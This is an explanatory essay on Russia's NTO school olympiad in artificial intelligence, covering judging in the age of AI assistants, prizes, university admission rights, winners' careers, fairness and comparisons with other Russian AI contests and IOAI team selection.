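Some of the skills the task used to measure remain useful. Suppose a team splits its data at random, so that pictures taken seconds apart end up in both the training set and the validation set. The model can then match two pictures by the same tree in the background, and the team sees an excellent score that falls sharply in the real test. A good AI assistant might notice the mistake, but a student who understands the problem will know to ask about it and can judge the answer.

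The individual exam is now better evidence of what a student can do alone, provided that supervisors keep AI out of the room. It has a small influence on the result, however: mathematics and informatics each count for 15% of a finalist's individual score, and the team's engineering result counts for 70%. In 2025 a student needed 71.57 points out of 100 to be a winner. If the tiger score converted directly into points, both members of the best team already had about 68 before their exam results were added. They would have needed only about 22 of the 200 exam points to win. (The same rules confirm that awards depend on quotas, of 8% for winners and 25% for all awards.)

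Giving the exam more weight would be the simplest response, but it would make the NTO more like the traditional olympiads it was meant to complement. A better option might be for the jury to question each pair about its solution. Students who had made the decisions themselves could explain why they chose a certain image size or how they checked their model, even if an assistant had typed the code. Experts in the robotics final already assess more than the result. With about 55 pairs in an AI final, ten-minute interviews would take one jury a little over nine hours, so two or three juries could finish in an afternoon.

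### A contest in which AI is compulsory

By contrast, the Higher School of Economics and Sber held a hackathon in late December 2025, called Improm(p)tu, where school students had to produce a short book or script using only GigaChat, Sber's AI model. They wrote no code. After a lesson on how to write instructions for the model, they had nearly four hours to develop an idea and finish the text. According to HSE University's *School Students Master Communication with GigaChat at HSE and Sber Hackathon*, academic competitions typically ban AI, and this was the first event of its kind in Russia.

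The organisers wanted to test whether students could give the model clear instructions, supply the right context and improve a draft step by step. Viktoria Permikina of Sber told the participants that communicating with AI was now a fundamental skill, like reading and writing. Sber has a commercial interest in that view because GigaChat is its product, but the skill is real. Anyone who uses an AI agent to train a tiger model also has to describe the goal precisely and notice when the result is wrong.

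Judging such a contest is difficult because there is no correct answer to compare a story with. Alexander Kirilin, who won in the script category, knew that GigaChat would evaluate his work, so he asked it which topics and styles would suit each examiner and repeatedly had it criticise his draft as an examiner would. He then revised the script, a play about his classmates at a hackathon.

This was a sensible strategy, and the rules evidently allowed it. But participants could keep consulting the same model that would later mark their text until time ran out. In the NTO's detection task, by contrast, students could submit only five scored solutions a day, and the final ranking in a machine learning contest normally depends on a private test that participants can't practise on. Without a similar safeguard, it is hard to know whether the winner of a prompting contest wrote the best script or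 the one best suited to GigaChat's scoring.

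## What do winners gain, and does it lead to work in AI?

It is unknown what the 18 winners of March 2026 received. Before the season began, Кружковое движение НТИ told participants across the NTO that they could win money or a valuable prize, do an internship, and enter university either without entrance exams or with 100 points in the Unified State Exam, Russia's school-leaving exam, whose scores decide most university admissions. The AI profile offered all of these in earlier years, and the university place was probably worth the most.

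### Money and internships

The 2024 final is the best guide to the prize money. According to Investment to the Future, the five winning pairs shared 4 million roubles, and each student received between 250,000 and 650,000 (very roughly $2,700 to $7,000 at the time), with an average of 400,000. If both members of each pair received the same amount, the six students in the second, third and fourth pairs averaged about 367,000.

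The cash prizes depended on the team result, so the two prize-winners in the winning pairs also received a share. The other 16 got a small smart speaker and a power bank, each worth far less than the smallest cash prize. At the undated final described in RIA Dagestan's report, the best finalists received certificates for 150,000 to 500,000 roubles.

Students also received internship invitations in both years. The 2024 invitations were for machine learning work at Sber and its partner companies. It is not known how long the internships lasted, whether they were paid or how many students accepted.

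Sberbank made a more specific offer at the 2025 final in financial software, another NTO profile. ITMO reported that the bank invited participants to intern at any time in the next five years. The long deadline is useful because a grade 10 student could finish school and most of a degree first. The invitation seems to have gone to all 50 finalists, not just the winners. If the AI profile works the same way, reaching the final matters more for an internship than winning it.

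### How an award becomes a university place

"Without entrance exams" is misleading because the student still has to sit the Unified State Exam. Russian universities normally rank applicants by their total score in several subjects, each marked out of 100, plus a few points for other achievements. A student admitted "without exams" skips this ranking. The weaker form of the right gives the student a score of 100 in one subject, but the student is still ranked.

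To use either form, a student has to meet several conditions:

1. **The profile is on the ministry's list for the year of the contest.** The AI profile was at level III in 2024/25. In the draft list for 2025/26, the NTO's profiles were at levels II and III, and AI was apparently at level II. Its level in the final version is unknown. A promotion would help, because universities can reserve their best terms for higher levels.
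2. **The student won the award in the right grade.** For 2025 entry, the Nizhny Novgorod campus of HSE University gave admission without exams for awards from grades 10 and 11, and 100 points for awards from grade 9 as well. Siberian Federal University, in *Приемная кампания – 2026* (2026), counts only grades 10 and 11.
3. **The student scores at least 75 in the matching exam subject.** Both universities set this minimum. The Nizhny Novgorod campus lowers it to 65 for some applicants, including those covered by the special rules Russia introduced for the Ukrainian regions it annexed in 2022.
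4. **The university accepts the award for the chosen degree.** Each university publishes its own table of olympiads, degrees and rights.

The contest is open from grade 8, but under the second condition an award in that grade brings no right at either university, so the student has to win another award later. Awards can stay valid for several years, however. In 2026, Siberian Federal University still recognised results in many olympiads from as far back as 2021/22.

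A hypothetical prize-winner scores 80 in Russian, 78 in mathematics and 76 in informatics, for a total of 234. If the university counts the informatics score as 100, the total rises to 258. With two marks fewer in informatics, the student would miss the minimum and have a ranking total of 232, which is 26 points lower than 258.

The NTO's big data and machine learning profile, a close relative of the AI profile, is an example of how this works for a specific degree. Winners and prize-winners, who competed by writing programs, could both use their result to enter the degree in fundamental and applied mathematics at HSE's Nizhny Novgorod campus, but only if they also scored at least 75 on the mathematics exam.

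Universities sometimes treat winners and prize-winners differently. At Siberian Federal University, a winner in the journalism section of one olympiad enters the journalism degree without exams, while a prize-winner gets 100 points in literature instead. But the university admits both winners and prize-winners of the All-Russian AI Olympiad to its computing degrees without exams.

Some universities offer less. In 2025, ITMO gave seven extra points to winners and prize-winners of the NTO's infochemistry and financial software profiles. The student in the example above would have gone from 234 to 241, a much smaller gain than a score of 100 would have given.

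NTO winners' admission benefits are less secure than those of winners of the All-Russian School Olympiad, the state's main contest in ordinary school subjects. According to Tambov State University's 2025 admission rules, federal law gives the school olympiad's winners entry without exams. An NTO winner's benefits depend on a list that the ministry revises every year and on tables that each university draws up. Investment to the Future wrote in 2024 that all 26 award-holders would enter leading universities without exams or receive 100 points, but that was true only for those who reached the minimum score and chose a university that accepted the award.

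Even so, the right to admission without exams can be worth a lot. It normally leads to a state-funded place, and tuition for a four-year computing degree at a leading Moscow university costs more than the largest cash prize of 2024. Many winners would probably have earned such a place with their exam scores anyway, but they gain certainty, and one bad exam in their final school year matters less.

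University admission is also a strong reason to enter olympiads. Danis Dinmukhametov, who competed at the 2025 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), told HSE University that he took up olympiads after deciding he wanted to study at a good university and realising he would need serious national and international achievements to get in.

### Offers at the airport

When the Russian IOAI team landed at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport on 8 August 2026, Stanislav Bliznyuk, the head of T-Bank, met the students, congratulated them and invited them to work at the bank, according to Vedomosti's *Школьников, выигравших мировую олимпиаду по ИИ, пригласили на работу в Т-банке* (2026). T-Bank is a large online bank that competes with Sber for customers and programmers.

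Sberbank did much the same nine days later. CNews' *Школьников, победивших на международной олимпиаде по информатике IOI, позвали работать в Сбербанк* (2026) reports that the bank invited four Russian students to work there just after they won medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics in Tashkent.

Employers meet these students well before they win anything abroad. The Artificial Intelligence Alliance, an industry group whose members include Sber and T-Bank, helps train the IOAI team together with Central University, a private university in Moscow. In spring 2026 the two held a training camp at Sber's corporate university for 60 students from 23 Russian cities, according to the Alliance's *The Russian National Team for the International AI Olympiad* (2026). One of that summer's gold medallists, Mikhail Vershinin, was about to start a degree at Central University.

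The universities recruit too. HSE University announced in 2024 that two members of the first Russian IOAI team had joined its computer science faculty.

The job offers are hard to assess because the pay, the kind of work and the starting dates are unknown, as is whether anyone accepted. Most of the students were about to begin or continue their education, so few could have taken a full-time job. The banks also got favourable press coverage for inviting about a dozen teenagers. But a company that keeps in touch with a gifted student for four years spends very little and has a good chance of hiring them at the end.

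The AI profile's winners are a larger and less famous group. Sber also invites other school students, so an NTO award is one of several ways to get its attention, and perhaps not the easiest. In July 2026 CNews reported that a Moscow student had been invited to a Sberbank internship after a contest for tenth-graders at School 21, a free programming school that Sber founded. The student had built a system of several AI agents that evaluates business ideas.

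### Where winners go next

The people who run the olympiad argue strongly for its value. Nikita Anisimov, HSE's rector and a member of the NTO's leadership, said at the 2024 awards that more and more winners and prize-winners were entering his university. He said they had experience that was hard to get outside a team contest with tasks from leading technology companies, and that internships made them feel needed while still at school or in their first years of study. In MSUPE's notice of April 2026, the education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, called the participants "future qualified personnel" and described a system that runs from career guidance to employment.

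The first half of that system, from school to university, is easier to check. In their 2025 presentation, the organisers listed the universities that NTO winners and prize-winners had entered, with percentages. The figures cover all profiles, not just AI, and the organisers gave no year for them. The percentages exactly match a group of 285 students, so it is possible to estimate how many went to each university.

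| University | Share of winners and prize-winners | Students, if the total was 285 |
|---|---|---|
| ITMO, St Petersburg | 47.72% | 136 |
| HSE, Moscow | 13.68% | 39 |
| Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology | 8.77% | 25 |
| Novosibirsk State University | 3.86% | 11 |
| Innopolis University | 3.51% | 10 |
| HSE, St Petersburg | 2.81% | 8 |
| 14 others | 19.65% | 56 |

Nearly half went to ITMO. It hosts several of the finals, so students spend a week in its buildings and meet its staff, and it rewards NTO results when they apply. About one in six went to the two HSE campuses combined, which fits Anisimov's claim that many winners choose HSE, but there are no earlier figures to show whether the number is rising.

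However, the figures probably leave some people out. The shares for the 20 universities add up to 100%, and the university with the fewest students on the list has three. If the list were complete, every university that winners chose would have attracted at least three of them, which is very unlikely in a contest with entrants from all over Russia. The organisers probably dropped universities with only one or two winners before calculating the percentages. They may also have dropped winners who went abroad, started work or did not study at all. Either omission would make the share at well-known universities look higher than it was.

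Winners' path from university to work is almost undocumented. There are no known figures on how many of the AI profile's winners completed a Sber internship, graduated in a computing subject or now work in AI. The first winners would date from the 2019/20 season, and those then in grade 11 could have finished a four-year degree in 2024, so there should now be a few years of graduates to survey.

Individual stories provide a little evidence. Diniyar Murtashin was at school in Sterlitamak, Bashkortostan, when he signed up for Sber's AI Challenge, a competition for young people. He then got into ITMO's Artificial Intelligence Technologies Faculty through his result in the NTO's big data profile. According to ITMO, he went on to win the AI Challenge category for school students with the best solution to a problem from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Nikolay Odegov, who was on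 the winning team in the 2025 financial software final, had entered the NTO three times and planned to use his award to study AI engineering at ITMO.

Both stories are encouraging, but neither student came through the AI profile, and both stories end before the student has a job. ITMO also has good reason to write about students who chose ITMO, and university news doesn't usually cover winners who lost interest and went into other fields.

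### Did winning help, or were they good already?

Even if most past winners work in AI, the contest might have had little to do with it. A 16-year-old who can train a neural network well enough to beat a hundred other finalists would probably have gone on to work with computers anyway.

The best-known research on this concerns mathematics. *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by the economists Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, compares the scores of about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000 with their later work in mathematics. Each additional point, out of 42, was associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations. Compounded over ten points, the difference in publications is about 29%.

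So scores on a few hours of problems at age 17 or 18 can predict something about a career decades later, which supports the organisers' belief that contests can find talent early. But this correlation does not show that the contest caused the success, because the same ability could explain both.

It is also unclear how well the result applies to the NTO. The mathematical olympiad tests individuals on problems similar to those in university mathematics, while 70% of a student's result in the AI profile comes from a project done in pairs. A student with a much stronger partner can finish well above their own level, so I expect NTO scores to predict individual careers less well, though they may better predict who works well in a team.

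Researchers could measure the award's own effect by comparing students just above and just below the cutoff. If a quarter of 111 finalists receive awards, the student in 27th place gets help with university admission and the student in 28th gets none, although only a fraction of a point may separate them. Students on either side of the cutoff should have about the same ability on average, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the award.

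The AI profile alone is too small for this comparison. Five students on each side of the award line in each of seven seasons would make two groups of 35. If 60% of those who just missed an award later worked in AI, the share among those who just won one would have to differ by about 23 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Combining the 21 NTO profiles that were on the ministry's list in 2024/25 for three seasons would give 315 students on each side and reduce the required difference to about eight points. The organisers have the rankings, so they would mainly need to find the students and ask what they do now.

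Such a comparison would still not measure what students learn by taking part. Someone who enters in grade 9, trains a first image classifier at home and fails to reach the final may choose a computing degree because of the experience. With more than 7,000 entrants a year and fewer than 30 awards, the effect of taking part could easily be the contest's largest. Measuring it would require a group of similar students who never entered, who are much harder to find.

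### Do the rewards go to students who already have the most?

A student at a specialised school may have teachers who know machine learning, classmates who want to form a team, and older friends who have been to a final. If such students win most of the awards, the NTO mainly gives another advantage to people who would have got into a good university anyway.

Some winners' accounts support this objection. Evgenia Chukarikova, whose team won the 2025 infochemistry final, told ITMO that everyone on the team had studied advanced chemistry and computer science at school and taken extra classes. She said the task baffled other contestants, but her team "felt at home". Odegov said his team could not have produced a good solution in time without its earlier experience. Artyom Mazur, one of the IOAI medallists, came to HSE from Gazprombank School in Moscow.

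The organisers can reply that students need little more than a computer and an internet connection to enter, and that some winners, such as the one from Kaspiysk in Dagestan, attend ordinary schools.

To show how common such winners are, the organisers would have to publish what type of school entrants, finalists and award-holders attended. Students from strong schools are probably overrepresented, as they are in most academic contests.

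The fairer comparison, though, is with exam scores, which would otherwise decide those university places and which also depend on good teaching and private tutors. A talented student at a weak school may have a better chance in a contest that rewards a working program than in an exam for which better-taught students have practised every type of question. That chance is limited because the student must also score at least 75 points in the exam.

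Agarwal and Gaule found that olympiad contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34% less in mathematics than those from high-income countries with the same score. Russian schools differ much less than rich and poor countries do, but the result suggests that talent often goes to waste without good opportunities afterwards. A guaranteed place at a strong university could therefore matter most to winners from the weakest schools.

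### What if they leave Russia?

The AI profile is meant to help supply Russia with AI specialists, and a winner who moves abroad does not serve that aim. Emigration is a reasonable worry. In December 2022 Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the workforce at IT companies, had left the country that year and not returned. Olympiad medallists are among the people foreign universities and employers most want, and many already read technical English.

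The number of AI profile winners who have emigrated is unknown. It can't be worked out from the organisers' university figures, because all 20 universities listed are in Russia and the percentages would add up to 100 however many students had gone elsewhere.

The rewards give winners reasons to stay in Russia. Foreign universities don't have to recognise the admission right, so a student who goes abroad at 18 gives up the most valuable part of the prize. An internship at Sber has a similar effect a few years later, when students are choosing their first job. But the rewards may only postpone the decision about whether to leave, because a graduate of ITMO or HSE with work experience is more attractive to foreign employers than a school leaver.

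The contest may also bring some talent into Russia. Students from Kazakhstan, Belarus and other countries have reached its finals, and a week at a Russian university could persuade some of them to apply there. Emigration by winners counts against the NTO if its goal is to supply Russian employers, but much less if its goal is to help gifted students, since a good job abroad is still a good result for them.

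## How does the profile compare with Russia's other AI contests for young people?

Russian school students can enter several national AI contests, whose names are easy to mix up. The state runs the All-Russian AI Olympiad and an AI profile within the All-Russian School Olympiad in Informatics. Sber, which supports the NTO's AI profile, also runs the AI Challenge. The strongest students can then try for the national team at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI).

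| Contest | Organiser | Entrants | Format | Individual or team | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTO's AI profile, 2025/26 | NTO and Investment to the Future | More than 7,000, grades 8–11 | Two online stages, then most of a week on site | Mostly team | Help with university admission; cash and internships in earlier years |
| All-Russian AI Olympiad, 2026 | The state; universities write the tasks | 69,000 applications from school and college students | Two selection stages, then two six-hour rounds | Mostly individual | 100 points in the informatics exam |
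| AI Challenge, 2026 | Sber and the AI Alliance | 16,000 from 95 countries, up to age 25 | Three stages from June to October on a company's task | Either | Prize fund of 15.6 million roubles |
| Informatics olympiad, AI profile | The state | Total unknown; school stage open from grade 5 | Short problems at the school stage | Individual | University entry without exams for final winners |
| IOAI, 2026 | International | 465 students from 105 countries | Two six-hour rounds of three problems each | Individual | Medals |

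### Two state olympiads with nearly the same name

The All-Russian AI Olympiad is the NTO profile's closest rival. It began in 2021 and offers a similar reward to students of about the same age. In the 2024/25 school year it was at level II of the ministry's list, according to www1.ru's *Winners of the All-Russian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), while the NTO's AI profile was at level III.

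The theme in 2026 was AI for the space industry, and the tasks used data from Roscosmos, the state space corporation. Students first solved problems in mathematics, algorithms and data analysis, then built and tested machine learning models. The final took place at MEPhI, a nuclear research university in Moscow. The Moskva news agency reported that three Russian students were named winners and eight prize-winners. The overall winner, Kirill Ivakhin from Penza Region, also won a trip to the Baikonur cosmodrome.

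Accounts of the final differ slightly. Moscow's education department counted 61 finalists and said they did team tasks as well as individual ones, according to the agency's *Московские школьники завоевали два «серебра» на Всероссийской олимпиаде по ИИ*. Even with team tasks, the final depends much more on individual work than the NTO's, where 70% of a finalist's mark comes from a project with a partner. A strong student without a suitable teammate probably has a better chance in the All-Russian olympiad. The NTO suits someone who is very good at one part of a project and can find a partner for the rest.

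The other state contest is part of the school-subject olympiads, which start in ordinary schools. Their informatics olympiad has four profiles: programming, robotics, information security and AI. The 2025/26 school-stage AI results from Инженерный лицей НГТУ, a lyceum in Novosibirsk, cover grades 5 to 11. An invitational round in May 2026 included even younger children. It lasted 90 minutes for the junior group and two hours for older students, according to Talent and Success Foundation's *ICT* (2026).

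At this level, students need little knowledge of AI. In one problem for grades 4 and 5, from the published solutions to the invitational round, three AI models answer 40 yes-or-no questions, and a fourth always gives the majority's answer. All four answer "yes" to 12 questions, and the fourth answers "yes" to 15 in total. Students have to work out how many times exactly one model answers "no". The answer is three, because the vote must have been two to one on the other three questions that the fourth model answered "yes". Real AI systems sometimes combine models by majority vote, but the problem requires only logic.

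The older students' problems are harder, but not necessarily closer to machine learning. One problem in olimpiada.ru's *Разбор заданий школьного этапа ВсОШ 2025/26 по искусственному интеллекту 9-11 классы* uses the term "cluster", which in data analysis means a group of similar items. In the problem, two numbers belong to the same cluster if their difference is divisible by k. Students have to find every k that sorts 1, 7, 21, 22, 28, 42, 43, 49 and 63 into exactly two clusters.

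A quick solution starts with 21, 22 and 28. There are only two clusters, so at least two of these numbers must share one, and k must divide their difference, which is 1, 6 or 7. That leaves 2, 3, 6 and 7, but 6 produces four clusters, so the answer is 2, 3 and 7. Like the exam problems in the NTO final, this is school mathematics with some AI vocabulary.

This olympiad has affected schools, which the NTO's profile is not known to have done. The education minister, Sergey Kravtsov, said that a new AI specialisation, taught from 1 September 2026, grew out of the informatics olympiad's AI profile, which was one of the most popular. According to www1.ru's *Neural Networks in Textbooks*, the specialisation is part of advanced informatics for the senior grades, and students learn how neural networks work and how to check an AI system's answers for mistakes. For now it is only for students who already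 take advanced informatics, but the ministry may later extend it to others. It could eventually reach far more teenagers than any of the contests, because nobody has to enter or qualify.

### Sber's other contest

The AI Challenge is less selective about who can enter. It has categories for children up to 13, those up to 18 and students up to 25. The youngest winner in 2026 was ten. Ivan Kiselev, a 24-year-old participant, was studying for a master's degree and working on business problems in his job.

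Entrants in AI Challenge choose one of ten tasks from Sber and other companies in the AI Alliance. VK wanted a program to judge whether users' complaints were justified, and Sber AI wanted one to find defects in 3D models. Individual entrants work on machine learning problems, while teams develop product prototypes, according to В городе N's *Нижегородцы приняли участие в конкурсе AI Challenge 2026* (2026).

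They also have much more time than NTO finalists. AI Alliance's *Real-world case studies, fierce competition, and young AI talent* (2026) reports that the main stage lasts two and a half months and the final two weeks. One earlier winner took a laptop on a trip during the final and worked on the task in every spare moment. Because participants work unsupervised for so long, it is hard to know how much of an entry comes from an AI assistant. They do have to present their work, however. Kiselev's team described its experiments to the organisers and answered their questions, and a similar check would help the NTO.

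The prize fund of 15.6 million roubles is almost four times the 4 million that the NTO's AI profile awarded in 2024, but more people share it. Twelve teams and 16 individuals won in 2026, so the average was about 557,000 roubles per winning entry if they received the whole fund, and each team had to split its share. The five winning pairs in the NTO's 2024 final averaged 800,000 roubles per pair. The NTO award also helps with university admission, so it is probably worth more to a student in grade 11.

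The AI Challenge attracts many more girls. They made up a majority of entrants in the individual tracks, and in the youngest category they outnumbered boys two to one. Only two of the 60 finalists in the All-Russian AI Olympiad were girls. These figures make it less likely that girls are simply uninterested in AI contests. They don't show that the AI Challenge's selection is fairer, because they compare entrants with finalists and nearly half of the AI Challenge's entrants came from abroad.

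### How Russia chooses its international team

NTO results counted only slightly towards selection for the 2026 IOAI team. Under Central University's *Критерии отбора команд для участия в Международной олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту (IOAI)*, all finalists of the NTO's AI profile received an invitation to the selection, as did finalists of the All-Russian AI Olympiad, the AI Challenge, the informatics olympiad's AI profile and several other contests.

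The invited students first had to get through an online qualifying round. Those who did well went to an on-site competition, after which the coaches ranked them by a total of up to 800 points:

- up to 600 for the on-site competition;
- up to 100 for results in earlier olympiads;
- up to 100 for the coaches' recommendation, which took account of teamwork, English and independence.

A winner of the NTO's AI profile received 10 of the 100 olympiad points, and a prize-winner received 5. Awards in the All-Russian AI Olympiad and the AI Challenge earned the same number of points. Awards in the informatics olympiad's AI profile earned twice as many, 20 and 10.

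In a hypothetical case, Ilya won the NTO's AI profile and scores 450 in the on-site competition, while Katya has no awards and scores 465. If the coaches rate them equally, Ilya's award narrows the gap, but Katya still finishes five points ahead. The invitation was therefore more valuable than the award points, because all 111 finalists received it and could then compete for the other points.

The on-site competition was the Northern Eurasia Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, held in early May 2026 at Sber's corporate university. The AI Alliance reported that the 60 students at the camp had 12 problems and competed for more than 30 hours. The remote rounds had 164 candidates from 17 countries, so 60 out of 164 is not the pass rate for Russians.

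Eight students made the team and trained for two months. At the IOAI in Kazakhstan in August, seven of them won gold and one won bronze. Russia ranked first for the third year in a row, ahead of China and Poland, and Artem Gorokhov of St Petersburg had the best individual result. The contest problems included controlling robots in a virtual environment, detecting text written by a language model, and making small changes to an image that cause a computer vision model to misread it.

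It is unknown whether any of the eight had been an NTO finalist. AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026) lists the medallists' earlier successes in the All-Russian AI Olympiad, the Asia-Pacific olympiad, the AI Challenge and "other prestigious" contests. The NTO is not named, but it could be one of those other contests.

The NTO may well have contributed less to the team than the All-Russian AI Olympiad did. The All-Russian final has almost the same format as the IOAI, with two individual rounds of six hours. NTO finalists spend most of the week improving one solution with a partner, which is good preparation for a job but less useful for solving three unfamiliar problems alone in a day.

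### Is a contest with more applicants harder?

Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko told the finalists of the All-Russian AI Olympiad that fewer than one in a thousand had got that far. That is correct for applications, about one in 1,150 of which led to a place in the final. But Moscow's education department said that just over 36,000 people from Russia and 47 other countries actually took part. About one in 600 of them reached the final.

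Nearly half of the applicants seem to have dropped out before the contest properly began. If the NTO's AI profile lost the same share of its 7,000 applicants, about 3,650 students were active, and one in 33 of them became a finalist. This is only a rough guess, because the two contests may count participation differently.

How much the All-Russian AI Olympiad has grown is unclear for the same reason. More than 18,000 students participated in 2024, according to www1.ru. By 2026 participation had doubled if the 2024 figure counts active students, or nearly quadrupled if it counts applications.

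For the AI Challenge, "participants" probably means people who registered. *Все флаги в гости. Конкурс AI Challenge заинтересовал молодёжь из 75 стран* (Осипов, 2026) reported more than 10,000 registrations in late August 2026, three weeks before entry closed. The final total was 16,000 participants, who submitted 44,000 solutions, fewer than three each on average. Keen contestants usually submit many versions to try to raise their score. If each active entrant made 15 attempts, fewer than 3,000 people would account for all 44,000 solutions.

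Even an accurate count of active students would be a poor measure of difficulty, because it doesn't show how good they are. Suppose two contests each have 200 very strong entrants and 100 places in the final. One also has 6,800 beginners and the other has 68,800, but no beginners reach the final in either. One in 70 entrants reaches the final in the smaller contest and one in 690 in the larger, but a strong student has an even chance in both.

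The selection for the IOAI team shows how misleading the ratio can be. Eight of the 60 students at the camp made the team, or about one in eight. By that measure, making the team was far easier than reaching the NTO final, but almost everyone at the camp had already done well in another contest.

A better method would be to compare how the same students perform in different contests. If most NTO winners failed to reach the All-Russian final, for example, while most All-Russian winners finished near the top of the NTO, the All-Russian olympiad would probably be harder, though the two might just reward different skills. The organisers have not published such a comparison. The nearest substitute is the points system for selecting the IOAI team, which gives equal weight to the NTO's AI profile, the All-Russian AI Olympiad and the AI Challenge, and double weight to the informatics olympiad. Its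 designers know these contests well, but they were choosing a team for one competition, so they may have valued relevance as much as difficulty.

### Are they the same students?

The contests clearly share some of their top students. The IOAI rules add up a candidate's points from every olympiad, which makes sense only if the coaches expected people to have entered several. The calendar also allows a student to start the AI Challenge in summer, compete in the All-Russian AI Olympiad in autumn, reach the NTO final by March and try for the IOAI team in May. Autumn is difficult because the final of the AI Challenge, the last stages of the All-Russian olympiad and the NTO's online stages all fall between September and December.

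At least one student, Nikita Pudovkin, won awards in more than one contest. He won gold at the IOAI in August 2026 and became a prize-winner of the All-Russian AI Olympiad in November. Only two of the seven gold medallists were still young enough to be at school by then, so at least half of those who could win another award did. Pudovkin did not win the national contest outright, which suggests that the competition in its final was strong or that results vary a good deal from day to day.

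In August he was listed as a student at a lyceum in Volgograd, but by November he attended a school in Moscow, and the city counted his award as one of its two. Some of Moscow's success in these contests may therefore come from students who grew up and learned to program elsewhere.

The overlap is probably smaller among ordinary entrants. The AI Challenge had 7,000 participants from outside Russia, and many others were too young or too old for the NTO. The size of the overlap cannot be known without comparing the entry lists. The published totals for the NTO's AI profile, the All-Russian AI Olympiad and the AI Challenge add up to 92,000, but the number of young people who seriously tried to solve a problem must be much lower.

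Entering several contests gives a student who wants a university place more chances to win a good award. One may be enough, so a second adds little, but doing badly at the NTO final matters less to a student who already has an award from November.
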